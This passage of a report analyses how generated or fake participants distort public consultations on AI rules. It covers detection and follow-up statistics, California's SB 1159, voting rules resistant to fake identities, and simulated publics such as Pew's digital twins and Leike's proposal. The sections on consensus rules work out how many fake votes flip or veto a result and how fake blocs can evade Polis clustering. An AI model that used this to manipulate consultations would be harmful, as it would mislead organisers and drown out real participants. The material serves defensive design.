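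Deleting everything the detector flags would still reduce the generated share in the original example from 5% to about 0.6%. Whether that is worth losing 475 genuine participants depends on who they are. If half of them come from a group that makes up a tenth of the genuine participants, the organiser would remove a quarter of that group, even though the detector's overall error rate is 5%.

Pew's results give some idea of who is at risk of being wrongly removed. Voter-file matching removed people who were not registered to vote or who guarded their privacy. Trap questions flagged respondents who said they were Hispanic 22 percentage points more often than non-Hispanic White respondents, and Sentry did so 19 points more often. Both also flagged more of those who said they were under 30. Pew thinks that bogus respondents often falsely claim to belong to these groups, which survey companies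 are keen to recruit. That is plausible, but nobody knows which flagged respondents were real, so the figures can't show how many genuine young or Hispanic people the screens removed.

Detectors of AI-written text also flag people who used a chatbot only to put their own opinion into words.

A flag is better used as a reason to check again. If a second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, both checks would flag 405 generated submissions and about 24 genuine ones. Two text detectors would probably not be independent, since both may misclassify the same formal prose. A text detector and a phone call are closer to independent.

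The organiser can also estimate how many submissions are fake without deciding which ones. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share flagged and divides by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate: (9.25% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 5%. The estimate is reliable only if the error rates are right for the people taking part. If the detector wrongly flagged 9% of the real participants instead of 5%, the estimate from the same 925 flags would be about 30 fakes, not 500.

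### Contacting people afterwards

The most direct check is to pick some submissions at random and ask the named senders whether they wrote them. The number of replies needed for a margin of error of *e*, at 95% confidence, is 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*², where *p* is the share of false submissions. Nobody knows *p* in advance, so statisticians use 0.5, which gives the largest number of replies. For a margin of 5 percentage points, that number is about 385.

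At the South Coast air agency, 5 of the 172 people contacted replied. To get roughly 400 replies at that rate, an organiser would have to contact over 13,000 people, about two-thirds of everyone who supposedly emailed the agency.

Even then, the 5-point margin would mean little, because those who did not reply could be genuine or fake. Suppose 10% of the 385 who replied denied writing their submissions. If the organiser assumes nothing about the rest, the false share of the submissions it checked could be anywhere from 0.3% to 97%.

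The organiser would do better to contact 385 people and follow up by phone and post. If 80% of them replied and 10% of those denied writing their submission, the share of false submissions would be between 8% and 28%. That range is still wide, but this approach requires fewer replies and far fewer messages. The organiser can raise the reply rate further by telling people when they submit that it may contact them, and asking how to reach them.

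Publishing commenters' names lets people check whether a comment was falsely filed in their name. An anonymous website, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, lets residents search many of the South Coast comments. This can expose the misuse of a real name, but there is nobody to report the use of an invented one. Publication also takes some privacy from everyone who did comment.

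Later accounts also make small follow-ups sound larger. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) refers to the three people who denied writing to South Coast as "a majority of respondents", without saying that there were five respondents. A coalition of California local governments wrote that "many" had been unaware of the messages.

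### What the checks cost and what they miss

Every check excludes some genuine participants. Requiring a passport or driving licence shuts out people who have neither. Estimates of machine-made responses on survey panels range from under 1% to at least 4%. At those rates, if 5% of genuine participants lacked the required document, checking it would remove more real people than fakes. The check could still be the right choice if the vote was close and one campaign controlled all the fakes, because the excluded people, unlike the fakes, would not all vote the same way. But they would probably be poorer than average or recent immigrants, and their views on AI may differ from everyone else's.

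Some people have identity documents but don't want to show them. The First Amendment Coalition, which campaigns for open government, told California legislators that agencies would have to interrogate members of the public to find out whether they had used AI, and that this could discourage people from taking part. Someone who works at an AI company and wants stricter rules for that company has an obvious reason to stay anonymous.

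Random selection therefore looks like the best starting point for a vote that will decide a rule. It protects against repeat entries better than a document check does, and the organiser needs little more than an address. Personhood credentials make most sense for votes that must be open to everyone. An open call for ideas may need no identity check, provided nobody treats the number of submissions as a measure of support.

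Identity checks can't stop a verified person from submitting a chatbot's answers. The person's credential would be valid and they would have voted only once, but the opinion might not be theirs. Supervised sessions, in which people answer in a room or on a call, make this harder, but they cost much more and rule out help that some people need.

### California's SB 1159

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1159, state senator Christopher Cabaldon's bill on AI in public participation. The Assembly had passed it 74 to 0 and the Senate 37 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) notes that most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year.

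The law excludes AI systems from terms such as "person" and "member of the public" in seven state laws, including those on public records, open meetings and environmental review. Cabaldon told the Los Angeles Times that AI is therefore "not entitled to three minutes at the school board meeting" (*California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment*, 2026). According to the Assembly committee's earlier analysis, no agency treated AI systems as people anyway, so the practical effect of this exclusion is unclear.

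A later amendment, which probably matters more, prohibits anyone from knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a real person contacted a government agency. This covers stolen names, but only where AI was involved. Someone who forges the same letters from a template, or enters names with a simple script, would have to be prosecuted under another law. The new section sets no penalty of its own.

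People may still use AI for their own submissions, as long as the "volume and frequency" are reasonably consistent with ordinary participation. The law does not specify how many letters that allows. CiviClick, the company behind the South Coast emails, supports the law and says its platform already complies.

Weinberg (2026), in *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking*, praised the bill's principle but noted that agencies would still struggle to determine which comments came from humans. The law lets agencies use verification tools that a companion law, SB 1000, requires AI developers to provide. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026), SB 1000 requires hidden marks in images, video and audio. The summary does not mention text, so the tools may help agencies detect a faked video appearance but do little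 to help them check 20,000 emails.

SB 1159 applies to dealings with government agencies. An AI company that consults the public on its own rules would have to put a similar ban in its terms of participation and decide for itself how to enforce it.

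## Counting contributions so that fake ones cannot decide the result

No affordable check keeps out every generated participant. How much harm the remaining ones do depends on the consensus rule, the formula used to decide from individual votes whether the public agrees. Overturning the view of 1,000 real people can take 800 fakes or about 50, depending on the formula and which result the attacker wants.

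### Majorities and supermajorities

Suppose that 1,000 real people vote on a proposed rule for a chatbot, that 600 of them favour it, and that it needs at least 50% of the votes to pass. An attacker would need 201 fake votes against the rule to block it, because the 600 supporters would then make up just under half of the 1,201 votes.

A two-thirds threshold makes it harder for an attacker to pass an unpopular rule but easier to block a popular one. In a vote with 1,000 real voters, if 40% of them support a rule, the attacker needs 800 fake supporters to pass it, since 400 + 800 is two-thirds of 1,800. If 70% support it, just over 50 fake opponents are enough to block it, because 700 is two-thirds of 1,050.

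If a rule needs at least a share *t* of all votes to pass, and a share *p* of the *n* real voters favour it, the number of fake votes needed to change the result depends on the gap between *p* and *t*. When *p* is below *t*, passing the rule takes *n*(*t* − *p*)/(1 − *t*) fake votes in favour. When *p* is at or above *t*, blocking it takes just over *n*(*p* − *t*)/*t* fake votes against.

| Threshold | Fakes needed to pass a rule with 40% real support | Fakes needed to block a rule with 70% real support |
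|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 401 |
| 60% | 500 | 167 |
| Two-thirds | 800 | 51 |

A supermajority rule therefore protects only the default, meaning whatever happens when a proposal fails, and in a process on AI rules the default isn't always obvious. Suppose participants vote on two statements: that a chatbot should give its opinion on abortion when asked, and that it should decline. Both could miss a two-thirds threshold, and the chatbot would still have to do one or the other. Its behaviour would then depend on the developer's existing written rules, or on what it learned in the rest of its training. An organiser should say what the default is before anyone votes, and choose a high threshold only if wrongly changing the default would be worse than wrongly keeping it.

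### How a small bloc can veto a statement on Polis

Polis, the platform used in the 2023 process, scores each statement by how well it does in every opinion group. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains the formula. For each group, the software estimates the chance that a member agrees:

(agree votes + 1) / (votes + 2)

It then multiplies the groups' estimates together. The added 1 and 2 set a group's estimate to one half when nobody in it has voted yet, and prevent a handful of early votes from producing an extreme figure.

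If two groups of 500 people are each 80% in favour of a statement, each group's estimate is 401/502, or about 0.80, and the score is about 0.64. Suppose 100 fake participants then join and all vote against the statement, and the software puts them in their own group. That group's estimate is 1/102, and the score falls to about 0.006, even though overall support drops only from 80% to 73%.

Fake participants can also raise a statement's rank, because organisers rank statements by score. If the 100 fakes agree with a statement that only 8% of each real group supports, it scores about 0.0066 and ranks just above the one that 80% of real people supported.

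The Computational Democracy Project says it made the measure this sensitive on purpose, so that even one small group united against a statement can keep it from scoring highly. This protects a real minority from being outvoted, but it also lets a group of fake participants do the same.

Whether the fakes get their own group depends on how the software draws the map. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. The software drops anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements and fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. It then compresses the table of votes into two dimensions that keep as much of the variation between people as possible. Finally, it tries dividing the map into two to five groups and keeps the division whose groups are most compact and best separated.

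The clustering would not separate the 100 fakes in several situations:

- They vote on the target statement and almost nothing else, so the software drops them.
- They copy one of the real groups on everything except the target statement. One vote among dozens barely moves them on the map, and they land inside that group.
- Their unusual votes concern a topic that has little to do with the two main dimensions, so the map shows them among everyone else.
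- Real opinion already divides into five clear groups, and the software merges the fakes with the nearest one.

If all 100 fakes end up inside one of the two real groups, the score falls only to about 0.53. An attacker who wants a veto therefore has to make the fakes vote the same way as each other, and differently from everyone else, on many statements. A script can do this easily, but the fakes then form a compact bloc that an organiser can see on the map.

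Faking agreement between groups takes far more accounts. Suppose two groups have 500 members each, and a statement has 80% support in one and 20% in the other. An attacker would need to add about 1,500 fake members to the second group to raise its estimated support to 80%, and so many newcomers would probably change the groups themselves.

Other formulas have different weak points. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) compares Polis with Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya. Remesh usually works with groups set in advance and scores a statement by its approval rate in the least favourable group. Fake participants can't create a new group, but they can claim to belong to an existing one. If ten regions have 100 real participants each, and 80% of the participants in each region approve a statement, 60 fake opponents who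 all claim to live in one region cut its score from 80% to 50%.

Blair and colleagues object to relying on any single division into groups, since that division may miss important disagreements. One of the measures they propose, pairwise disagreement, needs no fixed groups. It is equivalent to squaring the share of participants who approve a statement, then multiplying the result by how often two approvers disagree, on average, about other statements. A statement scores high when many people support it but agree on little else.

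The squared approval share was developed to measure common ground, but it also limits the power of fake participants to veto a statement. In the example with 1,000 real people, 100 fake opponents reduce it from 0.64 to 0.53, wherever they are on the map. The statement with 8% real support would reach only about 0.03 if the fake participants supported it. However, a real minority of 100 people who all object would also lose its veto.

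No formula based only on votes can give a real minority a veto and deny it to a fake one that votes the same way. An organiser who wants to keep the veto can calculate each statement's score with and without each small group, look for statements that fail only because of one group's votes, and contact that group's members to check that they are real. Checking 100 people closely takes much less work than checking 1,100, and if the members are real, the veto should stand.

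### What a voting rule can guarantee

John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) examines fake identities in computer networks where no central authority certifies who is who. In such a network, a newcomer can show it is a separate participant only by doing something one participant could not do twice, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit.

Douceur proved that an attacker with 100 times the resources of the weakest participant the network admits can pass such tests as 100 participants. If the tests don't all happen at the same moment, the attacker can pass any number of them one after another. He proved a similar limit for vouching, even when several others must vouch for each newcomer.

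The 2023 process used a test of this kind when it required participants to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, but they could do so at different times. A meeting that everyone attends at once comes closer to what Douceur's results require. He also pointed out that many systems implicitly depend on an authority. An organiser who allows one vote per phone number relies on phone companies to make extra numbers expensive.

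Economists and computer scientists have also looked for voting rules that make extra identities useless. They call a rule false-name-proof if no voter ever gains by casting more than one vote. Majority voting fails this test, and so does almost every other rule. To see why, suppose one person has voted for A and one for B. If a second vote for A improved A's chances, A's supporter could gain by casting it under another name, so under a false-name-proof rule it can't improve them. A second real person's vote would look the same, so it can't improve A's chances either, and neither can the 999th person's. As long as voting never harms the side a person votes for, A has the same chance with 999 supporters as with one.

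The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer showed more generally that, among voting rules that treat all options equally, the only ones fake votes cannot manipulate choose an option that everybody supports and otherwise pick a winner at random. If 1,000 people voted on rules for AI, they would probably not all agree, so the winner would be random.

The result assumes that extra identities are free and that nobody checks them. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) concluded that the most promising approaches combine the design of the voting rule with other defences, partly because organisations that want many participants are reluctant to burden them all with checks. Conitzer's earlier paper, *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, proposed checking only some of the votes, chosen after seeing how people voted.

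In a simple version for a yes/no vote, if the count is 600 to 400 in favour, the organiser tries to confirm that 401 of the supporters are different real people. If it succeeds, the supporters have won even if every opponent is genuine. With a count of 900 to 100, it needs to confirm only 101. If it can't confirm enough supporters, it discards the votes it found to be fake and counts again. Enough supporters still have to reply, because in the first example the result would stay open if 400 were confirmed and the other 200 never answered.

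*Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* (Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer, 2012) studies how far an organiser can trust a result when some false names get through. It assumes that each voter has a random number of identities, independent of how many other voters have. If 600 supporters and 400 opponents average three identities each, the count will be about 1,800 to 1,200, and the larger side will almost certainly still win unless a few people have vastly more identities than the rest. This is a reasonable model of people who vote again from a second email address, but it fits a campaign badly, as the student's millions of net neutrality comments show.

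### Giving the status quo extra weight

Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, avoid Conitzer's negative result by treating the status quo differently from any proposal to change it. They want a voting rule to provide both safety and liveness. Safety means that fake voters can't force through a change the real voters reject. Liveness means that real voters can still make a change if enough of them agree, even when every fake voter opposes it.

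In a yes/no vote where a share σ of all votes is fake, a proposal should need more than 1/2 + σ/2 of the votes to pass. The worst case for safety is that every fake vote is a yes. A proposal that exactly half the real voters support then gets σ + (1 − σ)/2 of the votes, which equals 1/2 + σ/2. A proposal that gets more than this must have the support of a majority of the real voters.

With 1,000 real voters and 100 fakes, σ is about 9%, and a proposal needs more than 600 of the 1,100 votes. If the fakes all vote yes, it needs more than 500 real supporters. If they all vote no, it needs more than 600, so a change that 58% of real people want would fail. With 500 fakes, a proposal needs more than 1,000 of the 1,500 votes, which the real voters can't reach on their own even if they all vote yes. The method therefore provides both safety and liveness only when fewer than a third of the votes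 are fake.

A similar principle works when the answer is a number, such as how many minutes a chatbot should wait before suggesting a break. If an organiser takes the average, one absurd answer can move the result as far as an attacker likes. Taking the median limits this effect, since 100 fakes added to 1,000 real voters can shift the result only from the middle real answer to the one at the 55th percentile. Shahaf and colleagues propose ignoring enough extreme answers to cancel that shift as well.

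All of this requires an estimate of σ. The paper suggests inspecting a random sample of voters, for instance by looking at their Facebook profiles, and then adding a margin for error. A profile is weaker evidence now that a model can write one, and the margin can make proposals much harder to pass. In the earlier example of a well-run follow-up, the fake share could be anywhere from 8% to 28%. An organiser who planned for 28% would set the threshold at 64%. If the fakes all voted no, a proposal would then need between 70% and 89% of the real voters, depending on the actual fake share.

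In a paid panel, a proposal needs less extra support to pass. At Westwood's estimate of 4% nonhuman responses, the threshold would be 52%, and a proposal would need support from at most about 54% of real participants. That seems reasonable for a panel of 1,000 voting on a contested AI rule, although the 4% estimate was a minimum.

People who don't vote make the problem harder. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, ask when a rule can respect the wishes of all the real people, including those who stay away. They add imaginary votes for the status quo, which has the same effect as raising the threshold. If σ is the share of fakes and μ the share of real people who abstain, both out of everyone including the fakes, the rule can provide both safety and liveness only if 3σ + 2μ < 1. They also prove that no other rule does better. In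 terms of head counts, the real people who vote must outnumber the real people who abstain plus twice the number of fakes. (The paper's own examples, such as 20% fakes and 20% abstainers, fall exactly on the limit and so just miss it.)

Almost no public consultation meets that condition. Meir and colleagues mention a participatory budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people voted. No counting rule could have provided both guarantees there, even if none of the votes were fake, because the people who didn't vote might all have disagreed with those who did.

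The condition is much easier to meet if the real people who vote are a random sample of the population. It becomes 3σ + μ < 1, which means that fakes must make up less than a third of the votes cast, however few people vote. In a finite sample, the safety guarantee holds with high probability but not with certainty. Besides keeping fakes out, random selection therefore makes a count that includes some fakes easier to trust. The benefit shrinks if the people who decline an invitation differ from those who accept.

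### Treating submissions as reasons

An organiser can also decline to count open submissions. When a US federal agency proposes a regulation, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires it to invite comments, consider the relevant points and explain the basis of the final rule. Courts expect the agency to answer significant comments, but it may adopt a rule that most commenters opposed.

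Repeating an argument adds no weight to it under this approach. If 20,000 emails argue that a fee on gas furnaces would hurt poorer households, the agency has one argument to answer, and its merit doesn't depend on whether a resident or a model wrote it. A process for setting AI rules could work the same way. If one submission points out that a rule against discussing suicide would stop a chatbot from helping a worried parent, the organiser should reconsider the rule even if nobody else mentions the problem.

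Some reasons do depend on who gives them. If a nurse writes that her patients have followed a chatbot's advice on doses, her account is evidence only if she exists and it happened. The organiser needs to check the people behind the accounts it relies on, which is much less work than checking everyone. An attacker who can't win a count might also submit so many arguments that staff overlook a good objection. A model can write 500 different arguments almost as easily as 500 copies of one, and the staff have to read them all or trust software to sort them.

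The main objection is that the number of messages sways decision-makers whatever the formal procedure. Elected officials have good reason to notice how many people seem angry. Neither the Federal Communications Commission nor the South Coast air board had to decide by the number of messages, yet campaigns paid to send them in bulk, and insiders at the air agency thought the emails had influenced the board.

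An organiser can respond to this objection by changing what the decision-makers see. Staff can group the submissions by argument and pass on each argument once, without totals, and the decision-makers can publish an answer to each. If they want to know how many people hold a view, the organiser can ask a random sample. This only partly answers the objection, because a campaign can announce its own total to the press and to every board member. The approach should work better for a mini-public, whose members don't face re-election, than for an elected board. An AI company falls in between, because it has no voters but does have customers and a reputation.

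Reasons also can't settle every question about values. People can hear all the arguments about whether a chatbot should write erotic fiction for adults and still disagree. Someone then has to decide which arguments weigh more. If the organiser does this alone, as OpenAI did in its 2025 exercise, the public has only advised. An organiser who wants the public to decide still needs to hold a vote at the end.

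## How a simulated public is built and why some want one

A chatbot's developer faces far more questions about values than it could ever put to a vote, because each vote takes weeks to organise. Some researchers want to put the remaining questions to a simulated public, in which language models stand in for people. They disagree about what a model needs to know about the people it represents, and about how to use its answers.

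Suppose the question is "Should a chatbot give its own opinion on abortion when a user asks for it?" and one member of the public is a retired farmer in Ohio. An organiser can simulate his answer in three ways.

### Personas, fine-tuning and digital twins

The easiest way to simulate a public is to describe each member in a prompt. The organiser takes one row from a survey, such as male, 71, white, retired farmer, rural Ohio, Republican, weekly churchgoer, and turns it into a short persona. The prompt tells the model to answer as that person and gives it the question and the permitted answers. The organiser repeats this with other rows until there are a thousand answers to count.

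Traits need to occur together in the rows about as often as they do in the real population. If the organiser draws party and religion separately from national totals, it will get the right numbers of Republicans and atheists, but too many Republican atheists.

The organiser also has to decide how to turn the model's output into a vote. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, for example 40% to "yes" and 60% to "no" for the farmer. If 100 personas share his description and the organiser records the most likely answer for each, all 100 vote no. If the organiser instead draws each answer at random using those probabilities, about 40 vote yes. Drawing at random preserves disagreement among similar people, but the split is only as accurate as the model's probabilities.

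Lisa Argyle and colleagues made this method well known in 2023 with GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) describes a test in which the model had to sum up Democrats or Republicans in four words. It mostly complied but occasionally wrote a mini-essay or nothing at all, as the human participants had. Argyle's team argued that a model given someone's basic demographic background reproduces the links between ideas and attitudes found in people with that background. They called this "algorithmic fidelity". A great deal of text shows what churchgoing Republicans think about abortion, but presumably much less shows whether they want a chatbot to comment on it. The model would therefore have to infer the farmer's answer from his other likely opinions.

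The second way changes the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. Each example consists of a survey respondent's background, a question and their answer. Training makes the recorded answers more probable. If 100 people share the farmer's background and 60 of them said no, the probability *q* of "no" that best fits their answers is 0.6, the value that maximises 60 log *q* + 40 log(1 − *q*). Training therefore pushes the model towards the actual split within the group rather than towards giving the majority's answer every time.

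Fine-tuning needs a large collection of real answers, and it helps most when the new question resembles those in the training data. In one test on polls from social media, models fine-tuned on traditional surveys did worse than general-purpose models.

The third way is to build a digital twin, a persona made from one real individual's recorded answers or interview. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes an early study in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues made twins of more than 1,000 people from interview transcripts in 2024. In an interview, the farmer might have said that he dislikes being told what to think and that his daughter once had an abortion. Both facts could affect his answer, and nobody could work out either from his age or party.

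An organiser can test a twin by holding back some of the person's real answers and asking the model to predict them. *Twin-2K-500*, from Columbia University's DAPLab, describes a dataset for this purpose, with answers from more than 2,000 people to more than 500 questions. Participants took about two and a half hours on average to answer them.

An organiser who wants a thousand twins must therefore recruit a thousand real people first, and saves money only on later questions. Recruitment also brings back the problem of generated participants, because a panel member might let a chatbot fill in the original questionnaire, and the twin would then imitate the chatbot instead of the person.

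### How Pew built its twins

In 2026 Pew Research Center built thousands of digital twins of members of its American Trends Panel, which it recruits at random, to test how well such twins work. The twins answered questions from three surveys that the members had taken between January and April.

Each twin started from a standard profile covering age, race, education, party, income, county, religious attendance, union membership, and whether and how the person had voted in 2022 and 2024. Pew added 71 answers that the same person had given in a 2025 survey, on matters such as whether most people can be trusted and whether more AI in daily life is good for society. The farmer's view of AI might be more useful than his occupation for predicting his answer to the question about abortion and chatbots.

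Pew then instructed another model, GPT-5.1, to act as a social scientist and write an "expert reflection" on each person, pointing out what could be inferred from the profile but was not stated in it. In one reflection, the model wrote that a young, college-educated city resident who was online "almost constantly" was likely to see a wide range of networks and news sources. That is a reasonable guess about such people in general, but the panel member had not said it. If it is wrong, the error becomes part of the profile and can affect every later answer.

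The simulated survey followed the human one closely. Pew's program asked one question at a time and added each answer to the prompt, so the model could keep its later answers consistent with earlier ones. Each twin received the questions and answer options in the same order as its human counterpart. Twins of people who had taken the survey in Spanish also took it in Spanish.

This procedure is expensive because the model has to process the profile and the earlier answers again for every new question. Pew's budget limited how many questions it could include, and the cost of running Claude Opus 4.6 led it to build only 6,700 twins for the January survey, which 8,512 people had taken.

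Pew could have spent less by asking the model what percentage of Americans would choose each answer, and it acknowledges research showing that such overall estimates are generally more accurate. It chose twins to see which groups and which kinds of question the model got wrong. Twins also provide a full set of answers for each person, which Pew could weight and break down by age or party like an ordinary survey. An organiser who only wants a national percentage may not need twins.

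### Leike's simulated mini-publics

Pew's twins answered separately and never discussed anything. In March 2023 Jan Leike, who was then at OpenAI, proposed simulating the discussion as well. Leike (2023), in *A proposal for importing society's values*, separated two problems: making an AI system suit its individual user, and deciding how it should behave towards everyone. He wrote that technology companies mostly made the second kind of decision by themselves, and that without a better process, commercial incentives could end up making it. His process has four steps:

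1. Staff collect value questions from chatbot conversations. They look for politically or culturally sensitive subjects, borderline cases under the content policy and defaults that people might dispute, and leave out questions of fact or mathematics.
2. People with varied backgrounds deliberate on these questions, and the developer records them. Each participant first writes a page or two about what shaped their views, such as their upbringing, politics, moral convictions and formative experiences. An AI assistant gathers balanced information for them, and they discuss the question and try to reach a compromise or a decision.
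3. The developer fine-tunes a language model to imitate each participant in the recorded discussions, given that person's background.
4. When a new question comes up, copies of the model with different backgrounds discuss it, and a voting rule or some other procedure combines their views into one answer.

The written backgrounds in step 2 are meant to improve on demographic personas. Leike thought demographic data was a poor guide because people in the same group often disagree.

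He suggested three ways to judge the trained model. Developers could measure how well it predicts the recorded words, as is usual in machine learning, but this is not very informative here because two people can express the same opinion in different words. They could also ask participants how well the model represents them. Finally, they could check whether the simulated group reaches the same decision as a real mini-public, which is the closest measure of what matters but also the most expensive.

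To combine the views in step 4, Leike considered letting the simulated participants talk until they reach a compromise, holding a ranked vote, and using quadratic voting. In quadratic voting, each person has a budget of credits, and casting *n* votes on a question uses *n*² credits. Suppose 1,000 participants have 100 credits each, and 100 of them care intensely about whether a chatbot gives opinions on abortion. If those 100 spend all their credits on that question, they get 10 votes each, or 1,000 in total. If the other 900 spend one credit each on the opposite side, they get 900 votes and lose. Quadratic voting therefore gives minorities influence over the questions that matter most to them. Among real voters it is vulnerable to vote trading, which a developer can prevent in a simulation. But the developer depends on the model to estimate how strongly each imaginary person feels.

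Leike illustrated the system with the example of a button beside every ChatGPT answer that would let a user object to it. Pressing the button would start a simulated mini-public to discuss whether the answer was appropriate, and the user could read the discussion or join in. If the mini-public disagreed with ChatGPT, the case could go to human reviewers and from there into training. An ordinary complaints form mostly records the views of people who complain often, whereas a complaint made with the button would only start a discussion, and complaining repeatedly would not affect the outcome.

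### The argument from scale

Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a long-standing trade-off in public participation. Mini-publics produce informed discussion among a few people, while referendums and online consultations reach many people in less depth. AI developers face the further problem that even a well-funded programme of mini-publics can settle only a few questions.

A mini-public could write a chatbot's rule on abortion, but applying it requires many smaller judgements, such as what to do when the chatbot is playing a character with strong views or when the user wants help choosing between two moral arguments. Leike argued that a democratic process can write an AI constitution but cannot judge each of the examples used to train a model on it. He estimated that a reasonably representative mini-public would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $300,000 each, convening one for each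 of a million questions would cost $300 billion.

He estimated that the cheap models of early 2023 could simulate a discussion lasting dozens of hours for about a dollar, which would bring the total to roughly $1 million. Difficult questions could cost much more. A simulation would finish in minutes or hours instead of weeks or months, so a developer could get a provisional answer while a problem was still new.

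Leike wrote that people should always take part in important decisions, through a real mini-public or another democratic institution, and he presented the simulation as a cheap approximation for less important ones. For those smaller decisions, the realistic alternative is a method such as Constitutional AI, in which a model applies written principles with no discussion. A simulated mini-public would at least bring in several points of view and leave a record that outsiders could read. Outsiders could also write their own background, add themselves to the simulation, or change the voting rule to see whether the result changes.

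Readers of the transcript can see that nobody mentioned, for example, religious users who want the chatbot to stay silent, but they can't tell from fluent text whether the winning argument would have convinced real participants.

Small questions can also add up to a large one. If simulated mini-publics object to opinionated answers in 10,000 separate conversations about abortion, they have in effect made a general rule, which real people could have voted on once. The argument from scale is strongest for questions that remain after people have settled the general rule and that have little in common.

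Checking the simulation against people reduces the savings. Leike wanted developers to keep validating some of the results with real participants. A developer would need about 385 questions decided by both simulated and real mini-publics to estimate how often the two agree, within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. If each real mini-public cost $300,000 and decided ten questions, the developer would need 39 of them, for nearly $12 million. Checking fewer questions would cost less but give a less certain estimate. A company running a million simulations could probably afford the full check, but a city consulting its residents on a chatbot could not.

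### The drawbacks Leike listed

Leike discussed the weaknesses of his proposal at length. Language models pick up harmful stereotypes from their training text, and he expected that reducing them through fine-tuning would take a lot of work. He also thought it would be technically hard to make simulated participants learn about a subject and change their minds during a discussion. Without that ability, the method would amount to a survey with dialogue added. He expected the imitation to be weakest for very unusual opinions.

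Accountability was another problem, because no person makes a simulated panel's decisions. People can question the members of a human panel about a bad decision, whereas a developer can read a simulated panel's transcript, change the training data and adjust the settings. Leike did not consider that critics might hold the company responsible, since it chose the backgrounds, the model and the voting rule.

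He also accepted that most people would not take part and would have to trust a complicated technology that few of them understand. The people recorded in step 2 would have far more influence than everyone else. Under these conditions, even an accurate simulation might lack democratic authority.

Two of Leike's claims conflict. He saw an advantage in being able to simulate people whom no organiser could recruit, even groups that may not exist. His example was an Asian transgender man, born in Sweden in the 1950s, who loves the novels of the science-fiction writer Greg Egan. But he also wrote that validation works only if the simulated backgrounds belong to real people who could deliberate themselves. A developer could simulate this man but would have no way to check his vote.

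Making simulated participants more intelligent raises a similar difficulty. Leike wanted them to reason better than people do so they could handle harder questions. But he noted that education tends to change people's values, so a cleverer version of the farmer might no longer hold the farmer's views. He left this as a long-term challenge.

Leike cited a 2022 DeepMind paper by Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, as an early step in the direction he had in mind. By his account, they collected people's preferences, trained a language model on them and combined the results using several formulas. As the title indicates, they sought agreement among actual humans.

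### Rehearsals and constitutions drafted by personas

Some scholars of deliberation would use simulated discussions more modestly, to prepare for real ones, and leave the decisions to people. A trainee facilitator could watch a simulated discussion, interrupt it, see how the participants respond, and then try another approach with the same group. These scholars also suggest using simulations to get quick advice on public opinion when there is no time to convene anyone. They favor these uses because they think mini-publics work well but are hard to expand. They regard completely replacing human deliberation as an undemocratic shortcut.

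Before a real mini-public discusses abortion and chatbots, an organiser could rehearse the discussion with a simulated one to find gaps in the briefing material. If the simulation misses an argument, the real members can still raise it. The online overview *synthetic respondents* lists similar uses for simulated surveys, such as piloting a questionnaire and testing how to frame its questions.

*Artificial Utopia* (2025) proposes studying democratic institutions with simulations in which language models supply the conversations between citizens. It also questions how well models trained on text from particular present-day cultures can represent changes in values. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) concludes from its results that simulated participants should not stand in for a public in policy decisions.

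A more ambitious idea is to let personas write the constitution. *democratic ai constitution round robin debate and synthesis*, a forum post responding to OpenAI's 2023 call for ideas on steering AI democratically, proposed that each voter submit a constitution. A GPT model would then pick two, simulate a debate between their supporters, and merge them into a text that both sides could accept, repeating this until one constitution remained. This would let people express their wishes in their own words without having to read a thousand rival drafts.

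In the worked example, the model also played the voters. It named five overlapping groups (millennials, women, conservatives, liberals and environmentalists) and wrote a constitution for each. The conservative constitution included limited government. In the simulated debate, the conservative persona raised this point again, and the liberal persona called for a balance between governmental and personal responsibility. The merged constitution omitted limited government. It covered only four of the groups, because the model stopped before it reached the environmentalists. It endorsed inclusiveness, individual freedoms and a balance between tradition and progress, but these principles don't settle specific questions such as whether a chatbot should give its opinion on abortion.

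The post acknowledged that the model had done little more than combine everyone's ideas and expressed hope that more rounds would help. But more rounds could also remove ideas. Merging 1,000 constitutions in pairs takes ten rounds, so a rule that appears in only one of them must survive ten merges. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each merge, it has about a 35% chance of reaching the final text. A rule that many voters proposed would have many more chances to get there.

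One commenter objected that the method relied too much on the range of opinion the model had absorbed from the web, and preferred to ask users for more input at every stage. The post's author agreed and suggested letting voters replace parts of the simulated debate with their own arguments. That would make the method less of a simulation and take more of people's time, which the method was supposed to save.

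### What organisations were doing by 2026

Outside AI governance, simulated publics are already a commercial product. According to Key, the New York start-up Aaru uses AI personas to predict election results, and a British company, Prime Radiant, has been developing simulated voters to help canvassers in a mayoral election decide what to talk about. In March 2026 the news site Axios cited a finding that most people trust their doctors and nurses, but did not at first disclose that the finding came from a simulation by Aaru.

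Buyers choose simulations mainly for speed and cost, but also to test ideas without leaking them. An AI company might want to test an unannounced rule in secret too. Prime Radiant's co-founder told Key that there is little demand for synthetic data in policy work because it lacks credibility.

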